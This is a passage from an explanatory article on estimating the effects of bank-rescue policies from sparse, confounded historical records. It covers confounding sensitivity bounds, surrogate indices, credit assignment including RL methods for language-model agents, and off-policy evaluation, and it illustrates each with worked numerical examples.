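At the true strength of 4, the range includes the true effect of +10, but it is 75 points wide because the model limits only the link between the hidden factor and the decision. The worst case therefore assumes that the hidden factor predicts the outcome as well as the limits allow. In the example the link to the outcome is weaker, since severe cases quite often succeed. With no limit on $\Lambda$, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. All these ranges assume unlimited data, so with 30 cases sampling error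 adds further uncertainty.

The ministry may not need to know $\Lambda$ exactly. The range first includes zero at $\Lambda\approx1.37$, where the hidden factor moves the chance of rescue from 50% to 42% or 58%. The conclusion that rescue does harm therefore holds only if officials' unrecorded reasons shifted that chance by less than eight points, which anyone who has worked in a finance ministry would probably find hard to believe. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) call the strength of confounding at which a conclusion no longer holds its *design sensitivity*. They recommend choosing a plausible strength by talking to the people who made the decisions.

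Jin and colleagues describe another way to choose $\Lambda$. The analyst leaves out each recorded factor in turn and notes how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If omitting a bank's size at most doubles or halves the estimated odds of rescue, 2 is a reasonable starting value. This assumes the hidden factor mattered about as much as the recorded ones, which may be optimistic if officials kept their most sensitive reasons out of the files.

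Papers define their confounding parameters differently, so the values aren't directly comparable. Namkoong and colleagues use $\Gamma$, which compares two hidden types with each other instead of with the average. In the severity example, the same confounding that gives $\Lambda=4$ gives $\Gamma=4\div\tfrac14=16$.

### Choosing when the range includes zero

The range from −28 to +4 includes zero, so the ministry needs a rule for choosing between rescuing banks and letting them fail. Jin and colleagues study two. One picks the option with the better worst case. At $\Lambda=1.5$ that is letting banks fail, because its success rate could be as low as 52.5%, compared with 40% for rescue. The other departs from a default only if the whole range favours doing so. If the default is to let banks fail, this rule also rejects rescue. They compare their rules with an earlier one by Pu and Zhang, which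 follows whichever end of the range is further from zero and so rejects rescue too.

All three rules give the same answers at $\Lambda=4$, and all of them are wrong, since rescue actually adds ten points. This can happen even when the range contains the true effect, because most of the range can lie on the wrong side of zero. If the ministry's default had been to rescue, the cautious rule would have kept it rescuing at $\Lambda=1.5$, because the gain from stopping could be anywhere from −4 to +28 points. The cautious rule's decision would therefore have depended on the choice of default, which no outcome data can settle.

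Allowing for hidden confounding can change a policy considerably on real data. In records from an American job training programme, the standard method recommended training for nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for more hidden confounding, their method narrowed the recommendation towards people with more education but lower past earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, the standard method enrolled no children, while theirs favoured children from poorer families with less educated mothers. They note that this fits the programme's mission. But nobody knows the true effect on each child, so the result is evidence that hidden confounding matters to the choice of policy, but doesn't show that their policy is better. Their guarantees apply to a single yes-or-no decision with a large sample, provided the chosen $\Lambda$ is large enough.

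### Several decisions in a row

A bank rescue usually involves a series of decisions, and the same hidden factor can influence all of them. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which the actions have no effect. To adapt it to banks, suppose that half are sound and only officials know which. Sound banks never cause a crisis and unsound ones always do. At each of ten steps, officials support a sound bank with probability 60% and an unsound one with probability 40%.

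A sound bank is 1.5 times as likely as an unsound one to receive support at any given step, and so $1.5^{10}\approx58$ times as likely to receive it at all ten. Therefore, 98% of banks supported at every step will avoid a crisis, compared with fewer than 2% of banks never supported. Standard off-policy evaluation would estimate a success rate of 98% for "always support" and 2% for "never support", when the true rate for both is 50%. With a single decision, the same confounding would have produced estimates of 60% and 40%.

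This example shows how bad the problem can get. Namkoong and colleagues do not prove that every sequence behaves this way, and hidden reasons that change from step to step may partly cancel out. But a level of confounding that looks harmless for one decision can be ruinous over ten.

Their proofs cover a milder situation, in which a hidden factor directly influences only one decision and the analyst knows which one. They give a lower limit on a candidate policy's value and compute it by fitting a regression that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. Under conditions that include good overlap and a correctly specified model, the estimate converges to that limit as the amount of data grows. The limit may be looser than necessary unless the confounded decision is the last one.

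They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with five decisions, where unrecorded illness affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. With a true $\Gamma$ of 5, the method could confirm that antibiotics were better up to an assumed $\Gamma$ of 5.6, while a cruder bound could no longer do so at 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, the standard estimate ranked the worse of two programmes higher even at $\Gamma=2$, and the new bound correctly showed that confounding alone might explain the advantage.

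Assuming that only one decision is confounded could be reasonable where an expert makes an initial judgement and staff then follow a protocol. A bank rescue might fit if ministers decide over a weekend and a resolution authority then applies fixed rules. It would not fit if ministers kept intervening. The test is still useful in that case, because if confounding in one decision can overturn a conclusion, confounding in several can too. But a conclusion that withstands confounding in one decision may not withstand it in several, and Namkoong and colleagues leave even the case of two to five confounded decisions as an open problem.

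Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step of an endless sequence, with the same limit on the odds as in the marginal sensitivity model, but they assume that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. This factor may be a fixed trait, such as a patient's attitude to risk, or may be drawn at random at each step. They also assume that the reward depends only on recorded information, so confounding comes through the hidden factor's effect on the next situation. Their bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is possible given the data and the assumptions. The bounds are hard to compute, so Kallus and Zhou use approximations for all but small problems.

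They warn that the analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative" if actions could influence the hidden factor in arbitrary ways. This is a serious obstacle for banks, because a guarantee or an injection of capital changes how sound a bank is, which is the hidden factor missing from the record. Their method also measures long-run average performance under stable conditions, whereas a rescue happens once and ends.

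*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) drops the limit on the strength of confounding. Its method scores each action with a weighted average. The recorded reward and what followed are weighted by the probability that past practice took the action in that situation, and the remaining weight goes to the worst possible reward and the worst possible next situation. For a single bank decision this gives $0.5\times48\%=24\%$ for rescue and $0.5\times62\%=31\%$ for failure, the lowest values in the bottom row of the table above. If past practice took an action one time in ten, the worst case gets nine-tenths of the weight, so the method will tend to favour common actions whether or not they were good.

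They trained the method on recordings of twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner. In Pong, the expert player aimed for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked much better than they were to a learner that couldn't see the opponent. The new method beat the standard one in every game where hiding part of the screen introduced confounding. The new method assumes that rewards fall within known limits and that the hidden factors are redrawn at random at each step. In Pong, the opponent's position carries over between steps, so the method may tolerate some departure from the second assumption.

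### Factors that past decision-makers knew

A ministry may have records of how severe past bank failures were but not know the severity of the next one when it has to act. For example, an investigation might establish the true losses two years later, while ministers have to decide in a weekend. A factor that the historical record contains but the deployed policy can't use is called a *runtime confounder*. Sometimes the obstacle is legal, as when an anti-discrimination rule forbids a policy to consider a protected characteristic. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this problem for sequences of decisions, following earlier work by Coston and colleagues on single decisions.

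It is tempting to delete the factor from the old data, since the new policy will never have it. In the severity example, that would bring back the comparison of 48% with 62% and the wrong conclusion. The analyst should instead keep severity when working out how likely each past rescue was, and leave it out only of the candidate policy. For one decision the weight on each case is

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x,u)},$$

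where $x$ is what the ministry will know and $u$ is what only the archive contains. For "rescue every bank", the weights are again 1.25 for severe cases and 5 for mild ones, and the estimated success rate is the correct 60%. Over a sequence, the analyst multiplies the weights for each step.

In simulations with 8,000 histories of five decisions each, Kim and colleagues found that deleting the factor produced worse policies as the confounding grew, and confidence intervals that usually missed the policy's true value. Their method stayed close to a policy that had full information. But in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with 20,000 histories, the correction made little difference to the policies learned. The method also assumes that the archive contains every confounder, so it cannot correct for unrecorded reasons.

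Correct weights remove the bias, but they don't provide the benefit of knowing the factor at the moment of decision. Kim and colleagues estimate this benefit by comparing the best policy that uses the factor with the best one that doesn't. In the Alzheimer's simulator, knowing the patient's disease subtype clearly improved the results, while a cognitive test and four biomarkers added almost nothing. For the ministry, knowing the severity has no value in the example, because rescue helps severe and mild cases equally. In the earlier example, however, rescue adds 30 points for half of all banks and takes away ten from the rest. Rescuing only the banks it helps would gain 15 points averaged over all banks, compared with ten for rescuing every bank. If a wider crisis costs 200 billion, an emergency audit that reliably told the two kinds apart before the ministry had to decide would be worth up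 to 10 billion.

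## Working with outcomes that arrive years later

Even if the ministry knew every reason behind past rescues, it would still have to wait five years to learn whether each one worked. The wait limits how often it can correct its policy. Meanwhile, conditions can change and many other decisions can affect the result.

### Four revisions in twenty years

Suppose the ministry adopts a policy in 2026. The first outcomes arrive in 2031, when it can revise the policy, but it can't judge that revision until 2036. By 2046 it will have made four revisions. Data from a thousand bank failures a year would make each revision better informed, but the ministry would still make only four in that time because each policy's outcomes take five years to arrive.

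With realistic numbers, the ministry could make only one revision in 20 years, rather than four. At three cases a year, it would need more than 11 years to collect 17 cases of each option, the number that limits its worst average loss to 3 points. The last of those cases would take another five years to produce an outcome.

A ministry that oversees many banks could save time by trying several policies at once. But some problems appear only after a policy has been in force for a while. If the government rescues any bank that holds more than a tenth of the country's deposits, banks may merge to pass the threshold, and the ministry can't test a remedy for these mergers before it notices them. Forecasting questions that resolve within weeks allow many more rounds of learning, but they concern events other than the effects of these policies.

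Evidence also goes out of date during the wait. Suppose rescue had a ten-point advantage in 2021, but that advantage shrank by two points a year as online banking made bank runs faster. When the outcomes of the 2021 cases arrive in 2026, they correctly show a ten-point advantage for 2021, but the advantage has since disappeared.

### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

An early measurement of success would help with both problems. A *surrogate* is a measurement that stands in for an outcome that arrives later. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and the ministry might use a bank's solvency one year after the decision. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate:

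$$Y \perp A \mid S, X.$$

Here $S$ is the surrogate, $A$ the action, $Y$ the final outcome and $X$ what the ministry knew beforehand, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". If two groups of banks looked alike before the decision and are equally solvent a year after it, they must have the same chance of five-year success, even if governments rescued only one group.

The condition fails if rescue affects the outcome in a way that doesn't show up in solvency. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that it can also fail when the rescue's whole effect passes through solvency, if a hidden factor influences both solvency and the final outcome. Good management is a plausible example. Well-managed banks are more likely to be solvent after a year and to do well later, so part of the historical link between solvency and success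 reflects their management. A rescue can make a badly managed bank solvent without improving its management, so an analyst who relies on the historical link will overestimate the rescue's long-term benefit.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. They use two data sets, both incomplete:

| Data set | Treatment | Surrogates | Long-term outcome |
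|---|---|---|---|
| Recent cases | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Older cases | Not recorded | Known | Known |

The analyst first uses the older cases to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the surrogates and the background facts:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x].$$

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The analyst calculates it for every recent case, then compares its average for treated and untreated cases. If the model is linear, this is the same as multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its weight in the prediction and adding the results. For example, if rescue raises solvency by 10 points and deposits by 4, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, the estimated long-term effect is $5+1=6$ points.

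The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is no hidden confounding in the recent cases, so a ministry without a randomised experiment still faces all the problems of the previous section. The second is Prentice's condition. The third, *comparability*, requires cases with the same surrogates and background to have the same distribution of outcomes in both data sets. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with data of this kind, because no case has both a known treatment and a known long-term outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to relax the method's requirements by using proxies for hidden factors.

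### Nine years of results from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside County randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and later researchers followed both groups for nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

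Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes to imitate an analyst who couldn't wait for them. They used 13,725 people from trials of the same programme in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older data set, and ignored which of them had received the training. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of practice in industry, calls a short-term effect used in this way an "autosurrogate".

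| Quarters of data | Naive estimate, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefits faded. The index's estimate for earnings was also close, at 239 dollars a quarter compared with a measured 249. Its standard error for employment was 0.6 points, half that of the direct measurement, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 35%. This precision depends on Prentice's condition, and the standard error doesn't account for the risk that the condition is false.

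The result is encouraging, partly because Riverside differed from the other counties. Its participants had different backgrounds, and its programme pushed people to take any job quickly, while the others emphasised training more. But the test was fairly easy, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average the index had to predict, and people who have a job now tend to have one later. One-year solvency, by contrast, isn't part of five-year success in the same way.

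The number of quarters also matters. With only one quarter, the index missed more than four fifths of the effect. When Athey and colleagues restored the missing data, they found clear violations of Prentice's condition with three quarters or fewer. Without those data, an analyst could have seen the estimate level off but not confirmed that it had reached the right value.

They therefore propose a library of surrogate indices that researchers have checked against long-term results in several similar programmes. The *Review of Economic Studies* published their paper in September 2025, after they corrected an error in an earlier calculation of the method's precision. A library could work well for job training programmes, which governments repeat often. For bank rescues, each check would need a set of rescues with known five-year outcomes, which the ministry lacks.

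Companies can check their surrogates more easily. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions at Netflix based on a two-week index with decisions based on two months of results. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% were also favoured by the two-month results. The index missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results favoured, so Netflix would need about 53% more tests for the same gains. The shorter tests may still be worthwhile, since four of them fit into roughly two months. The ministry can't increase the number of bank failures it learns from, but a reliable one-year surrogate would let it revise its policy 20 times in 20 years instead of four.

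Surrogates can also help in learning a policy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) trained one policy on a surrogate index and others on revenue over the first one to six months, then evaluated them all on 18 months of actual revenue. The policies trained on early revenue did not detectably beat existing practice, while the one trained on the index did better.

### A rescue that improves the surrogate and does harm

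Suppose that rescue raises the share of banks that are solvent after one year by 20 points. In older records of banks that received no help, each extra point of solvency went with half a point more five-year success. The ministry's index therefore predicts that rescue will raise five-year success by

$$20 \times 0.5 = 10 \text{ points}.$$

But rescued banks also expect the government to save them again, so they make riskier loans. Because few of these loans go bad within a year, they hardly affect one-year solvency, but they reduce five-year success by 15 points. The true effect of rescue on five-year success is $10-15=-5$ points. A ministry that trusts the index will expand a harmful policy. Statisticians call this a *surrogate paradox*.

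The ministry can at least work out how large such a side effect would have to be to make the prediction wrong. Rescue helps only if effects that bypass solvency lower the outcome by less than 10 points. Athey and colleagues derive a more general limit. If the treatment changes the outcome by at most $c$ points among cases with the same surrogates and background, the true effect is within $c$ points of the index's estimate, provided the other assumptions hold. With $c=15$, the effect of rescue could be anywhere from −5 to +25 points.

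Measuring more things early on can also help. Suppose the ministry adds the share of banks with very risky loan books to its index. If rescue raises that share by 30 points, and each point has been associated with half a point less success at equal solvency, the index falls by 15 and gives the correct answer. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. Clicks may predict purchases for informative adverts, but a clickbait advert gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Time spent on the website helps to distinguish the two. The danger is greater when an organisation uses the surrogate to choose its policy, because it may pick the policy that is best at producing clicks. In both examples, the analyst has to think of the side effect before it does harm.

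The same pattern occurred in medicine in the 1980s, when doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors who had frequent irregular heartbeats. Such patients were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first confirmed that the drugs suppressed irregular beats in 1,498 patients, then randomly assigned them to one of the drugs or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The treated patients' death rate was more than twice as high even though the surrogate, irregular beats, had improved, and doctors discovered this only through a randomised trial that counted deaths.

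### Dividing one outcome among many decisions

Even with a surrogate for the final outcome, the ministry still has to work out how much each decision contributed to the result, which is the problem of credit assignment. A government that makes ten yes-or-no decisions during a rescue can combine them in 1,024 ways, and 30 cases can cover at most 30 of those combinations.

One approach is to credit each event only with what happens soon afterwards. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) use it in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* to estimate how late food deliveries affect Uber's customers. They assume that lateness is effectively random once they account for the details of the order, and that its effect on later behaviour fades exponentially. They can then count what each customer does over a fixed period after a delivery, and the error from ignoring later behaviour shrinks quickly as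 the period gets longer. Their public tests use only a simulator because Uber's data are confidential. The assumption of fading effects would be hard to defend for a bank rescue, since the harm from risky lending may grow for years before anyone sees it.

*Temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses a running estimate of the chance of success. Suppose a bank in trouble on Friday has a 50% chance of a good outcome. An emergency loan raises the estimate to 60%, a leak to the press lowers it to 40%, and a guarantee raises it to 70%. Five years later the case ends well. The loan gets 10 points of credit, the leak gets −20, the guarantee gets 30, and whatever happened afterwards gets the remaining 30. The credits add up to 50, the difference between the initial 50% and the final 100%.

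These estimates have to come from somewhere. The program starts with rough guesses and, after each step, moves its estimate for the earlier situation $s_t$ a little towards its estimate for the next one:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)].$$

$V$ is the estimated chance of success, and $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. In the example, the estimate for Friday's situation would rise from 50% to 51% after the loan. At the end of a history, the program uses the actual outcome in place of the next estimate. Over many histories, the effect of final outcomes spreads back to the estimates for earlier situations.

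The method in effect uses the next situation as a surrogate for the final outcome, so it can fail in the same way that surrogates do. If the description of the situation includes solvency but not risky lending, a guarantee that encourages risky lending will get credit for the solvency. The method also needs enough final outcomes to make its estimates accurate.

*Hindsight* methods start from the outcome and ask which actions were unusually common in the histories that ended well. Suppose governments issued a guarantee in 12 of the 30 cases, and 15 cases succeeded, nine of them with a guarantee. Guarantees appear in 60% of the successes but only 40% of all cases, so the ratio is 1.5. By Bayes' rule,

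$$\frac{P(\text{guarantee}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{guarantee})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{guarantee})}{P(\text{success})}=\frac{0.75}{0.50}=1.5.$$

An action gets more credit if its ratio is above 1 and less if it is below 1. But the right-hand side is the ordinary comparison of success rates, so hindsight adds no information beyond the 30 cases. The ratio is also confounded if governments mainly gave guarantees to sound banks.

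### Results from language-model agents

Researchers have recently made progress on credit assignment for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. Every action in an attempt gets the same score, which is how many standard deviations the attempt's result is above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in the successful attempts, useful or not, gets +1.73, and every action in the failed attempts gets −0.58. Useless actions appear in both successes and failures, so their scores tend to cancel out over many attempts.

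In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model the successful end result after an attempt, then calculate the probability it now gives each action it took. Actions with a higher probability than the attempt's average get more credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that allows up to 50 steps, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

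When the model scored its own actions, it easily identified that cleaning an object had completed a cleaning task, but it sometimes gave too little credit to walking to the right place or opening a cupboard. When Tan and colleagues passed some of each step's credit back to the step before it, success on ALFWorld reached 96.9%.

In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) pool the attempts at a task, merge identical situations, and estimate the chance of success from each one without asking the model. They then credit each action according to how much it changed that chance. A model of the same size reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 73.4% under GRPO. Their GRPO baseline is lower than the one Tan and colleagues used, so comparing the two gains directly would exaggerate the newer method's advantage.

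Some evidence also suggests that the gains come from crediting the right steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts, for each step, the balance between credit for the whole attempt and credit for that step. With a smaller model, this achieved 96.9% success on ALFWorld. Randomly shuffling the same balances among the steps of each attempt reduced success to 88.5%. The main result comes from a single trained model at its best-scoring point in training, so it is probably slightly too high.

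### Why a ministry can't copy the agents

These methods depend on many attempts that are easy to repeat. Tan and colleagues trained on ALFWorld for 150 rounds, running 16 tasks eight times each in every round, for a total of 19,200 attempts. Zhu and colleagues' method matches GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training, or around 50 rounds. If each round took five years, a ministry would need about 250 years to complete that many, even if it had 128 suitable banks for each round.

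More banks would not solve the problem if each one were different. GRPO learns by comparing attempts that start from the same situation. A bank that fails once has a group of one, whose result equals the group's average, so the score is zero whether the rescue succeeds or not. The ministry could group similar banks, but then differences between the banks would affect the scores. Zhu and colleagues' method gives no step credit to a situation that occurs only once, and in a detailed enough record of bank rescues, every situation would occur only once. Their derivation also assumes that the same action in the same situation always leads to the same next situation. This is reasonable for opening a simulated cupboard, but frightened depositors may react differently to the same guarantee.

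*Process rewards* are a possible way to avoid the need for repetition. A judge scores each step as it happens instead of waiting for the final outcome. This works well if the judge can recognise a good step, as a mathematician can when checking each line of a proof. Tan and colleagues note that models trained to give such scores rely on costly human annotation, are sensitive to noise, and generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations.

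For a bank rescue, the judge would already need to know whether an early guarantee helps, which is one of the things the ministry hopes to learn. Experts could still penalise well-understood mistakes, such as lending without checking the collateral. But a policy trained on their scores would learn to do what they approve of, so it would repeat any mistake they made about guarantees. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that perform long tasks, that if the step scores used in training and evaluation share the same assumptions about progress, the evaluation may not reveal that those assumptions are wrong. The ministry should therefore keep five-year outcomes as the final test, even if it uses step scores in the meantime.

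It can also make its future records more useful for credit assignment. At each major step of a rescue, officials could write down the bank's condition, the options they considered and their estimate of the chance of success. Analysts could later see which actions changed the estimates, and check the estimates against the outcome after five years. Ten estimates from one rescue would share a single outcome, so in that check they would count as much closer to one case than to ten.

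## Estimating the value of a policy that was never followed

Suppose all the five-year outcomes have arrived and the record contains every confounder. The ministry has drafted a policy for the ten main decisions in a rescue, from the first emergency loan to the sale of the bank. No government has followed this policy from start to finish, so the ministry has to estimate its value from histories in which governments often did something else.

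### Reweighting the histories

*Importance sampling* gives each history a weight according to how much more or less likely it would have been under the candidate policy. Under past practice $\mu$, the probability of a history with $H$ decisions is

$$P_\mu = p(s_1)\,\mu(a_1\mid s_1)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\,\mu(a_2\mid s_2)\cdots\mu(a_H\mid s_H)\,p(Y\mid s_H,a_H),$$

where each situation $s_t$ may include everything that has happened so far. Under the candidate policy $\pi$, the actions have different probabilities, but depositors and markets respond to a given action as they did before. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels every term except the actions:

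$$w=\frac{P_\pi}{P_\mu}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The policy value is the sum of $P_\pi Y$ over all possible histories. This equals the sum of $P_\mu\,wY$, which is the average of $wY$ under past practice. The analyst can therefore estimate the policy value by multiplying each recorded outcome by its weight and averaging the results.

For example, suppose governments made an emergency loan 60% of the time and then guaranteed deposits 40% of the time, while the candidate policy would make the loan 90% of the time and then guarantee deposits 80% of the time. A history with both actions has a weight of $(0.9/0.6)\times(0.8/0.4)=3$, so it counts as three histories. A history with neither action has a weight of $(0.1/0.4)\times(0.2/0.6)=1/12$.

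The analyst doesn't need a model of how depositors behave, and the estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many records. But the analyst needs the probabilities of the decisions under past practice, which nobody recorded for bank rescues, and has to estimate them from the same 30 cases. The cancellation also fails if banks change their behaviour in anticipation of the policy, for example by merging to qualify for rescue. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that every method of this kind requires the ratios to be finite, which is the overlap condition again.

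### How much of the record is left

A few heavily weighted histories can dominate the average. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of histories. Four histories with weights of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have an effective sample size of $25/10.5\approx2.4$. The formula is an approximation, and its result can be too high if the record lacks the histories that the candidate policy would usually produce, because the remaining weights may all be small and similar. The average weight provides a check, since it should be close to 1 in a large record.

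Many candidate policies specify exactly one action for each situation, so a history that departs from such a policy even once has a weight of zero. If past practice chose evenly between two actions at each of ten decisions, a history matches the candidate policy with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. About 10 histories out of 10,000 would then be usable. With 30 histories, there is a 97% chance that none match.

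| Past practice agrees with the candidate policy at each decision | Number of decisions | Share of the record left | Left from 30 | Left from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 3 | 12.5% | about 4 | 1,250 |
| 50% of the time | 10 | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |
| 90% of the time | 3 | 73% | 22 | 7,290 |
| 90% of the time | 10 | 35% | 10 | 3,490 |
| 90% of the time | 30 | 4% | 1 | 420 |

The sepsis evaluation had the same problem, with 3,855 patients giving the precision of a few dozen. In the coin-toss case with ten decisions, the ministry would need about 17,400 cases to obtain 17 matching histories, the number per option that limits its worst average loss to 3 points. At three cases a year, that would take about 5,800 years.

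Smaller departures from past practice cost much less. The effective sample size is roughly the number of histories divided by the average squared weight. If past practice chose evenly and the candidate policy would choose one of the two actions 70% of the time, each decision multiplies the average squared weight by

$$0.5\times1.4^2+0.5\times0.6^2=1.16.$$

Suppose each of 30 recorded cases involved ten decisions between two options, and the policy that was followed chose each option 50% of the time. Importance weighting can use these cases to estimate the value of a new policy that chooses one of the options 70% of the time, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 7 cases that followed the new policy. This effective sample size is 30 divided by the mean squared weight, which grows by a factor of 1.16 with each decision and reaches 4.4 after ten. If the new policy chose that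 option only 55% of the time, the effective sample size would be about 27.

Decisions on which the candidate policy follows past practice have a ratio of 1, so they don't reduce the number of matching histories. If the ministry wants to change only three of its ten decisions and lets officials make the other seven as they always have, about four histories will match instead of none.

### Less variable weights

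Plain importance sampling can produce impossible estimates. Suppose the candidate policy differs from past practice only by fixing three choices that were previously made by coin toss, and four of the 30 histories match it. Each matching history has a weight of $2^3=8$. If all four succeeded, the estimated success rate is $4\times8/30=107\%$.

Normalised weights prevent this. The analyst divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories, so the estimate becomes $32/32=100\%$. This introduces some bias. With a single history, the normalised estimate is just that history's outcome, whatever its weight, so on average it gives the value of past practice. The bias disappears as the record grows, and Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, report that the variance is lower. Neither version gives a precise estimate from four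 histories. If the true success rate is 60%, the 95% margin of error with four cases is about 48 points.

*Per-decision* weights help when some results arrive before the last decision. Suppose the ministry also wants to estimate how much public money the candidate policy would spend. Spending between the third and fourth decisions can't depend on the last seven decisions, so the analyst can weight it by the first three ratios alone. In the coin-toss case, this gives a matching history a weight of 8 instead of 1,024. Jiang and Li describe the normalised per-decision version as the most practical of these estimators. But a wider crisis is an outcome at the end of the history, so its weight still includes all ten ratios, and per-decision weights don't improve the estimate.

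### Working backwards from the outcome

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for whole histories that match. It estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the chance of success if the government takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows the candidate policy from then on. The analyst starts with the last decision, where $Q$ is an ordinary prediction of the outcome, and works backwards:

$$\hat Q_t(s,a)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s,\;a_t=a\big],\qquad \hat V_t(s)=\hat Q_t(s,\pi(s)).$$

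In words, the estimated value of an action is the average estimated value of the situations to which it leads.

Suppose governments decided by coin toss whether to lend to a bank on Friday and whether to guarantee its deposits on Monday. By Monday, 70% of banks with a loan and 40% of banks without one are calm, and the rest face a run. The success rate is 60% for banks that face a run and get a guarantee, and 80% for calm banks that don't get one. The candidate policy is to lend on Friday and guarantee deposits on Monday only if the bank faces a run.

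A run on Monday therefore has a value of 60%, and calm has a value of 80%. Lending on Friday has a value of $0.7\times80+0.3\times60=74\%$. Not lending and then following the same rule on Monday has a value of $0.4\times80+0.6\times60=68\%$, so the loan seems to help.

This calculation uses more of the record than importance sampling does. The 60% comes from every bank that faced a run and received a guarantee, including banks that had no loan. Importance sampling would discard the banks without a loan because they don't match the candidate policy on Friday. The advantage grows with the number of decisions. In the coin-toss case with ten decisions, each step of the backward calculation can use about half of the record.

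The method assumes that the description of each situation is complete. Suppose a run despite a loan signals deeper trouble, so a guarantee then works only 40% of the time, compared with 70% in runs at banks without a loan. Twice as many runs occur without a loan, so the average is still 60%, and the method still gives 74% for lending. The correct value of lending is $0.7\times80+0.3\times40=68\%$, and that of not lending is $0.4\times80+0.6\times70=74\%$. The method therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and more data would not correct this.

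Here the analyst could fix this by including Friday's loan in the description of Monday's situation. But a real rescue may involve dozens of details like this, and including them all would leave too few banks in each situation. Jiang and Li warn that the bias of such estimates is generally hard to measure from the data.

### Correcting a model with real outcomes

A doubly robust estimator starts from a model like this one and uses importance weights to correct it. When success is known only at the end, the estimate is

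$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat V(s_1^{i})+\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t^{i}\big[\hat V(s_{t+1}^{i})-\hat Q(s_t^{i},a_t^{i})\big]\Big),$$

where $w_t$ is the product of the first $t$ ratios and the last $\hat V$ is the actual outcome. Each bracket measures how much better or worse things went than the model predicted at that step.

In the loan example, the model's estimate is 74%. The model is wrong about guaranteed banks in runs, both with and without a loan, but those without a loan have a weight of zero because the candidate policy always lends. Among banks that had a loan, a run and a guarantee, the model predicted 60% success and the actual figure was 40%. These banks make up 7.5% of the record, and each has a weight of $2\times2=4$. The correction is $0.075\times4\times(-20)=-6$ points, which gives the correct answer of 68%. But 7.5% of 30 cases is about two banks, so the ministry's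 correction would depend almost entirely on their outcomes.

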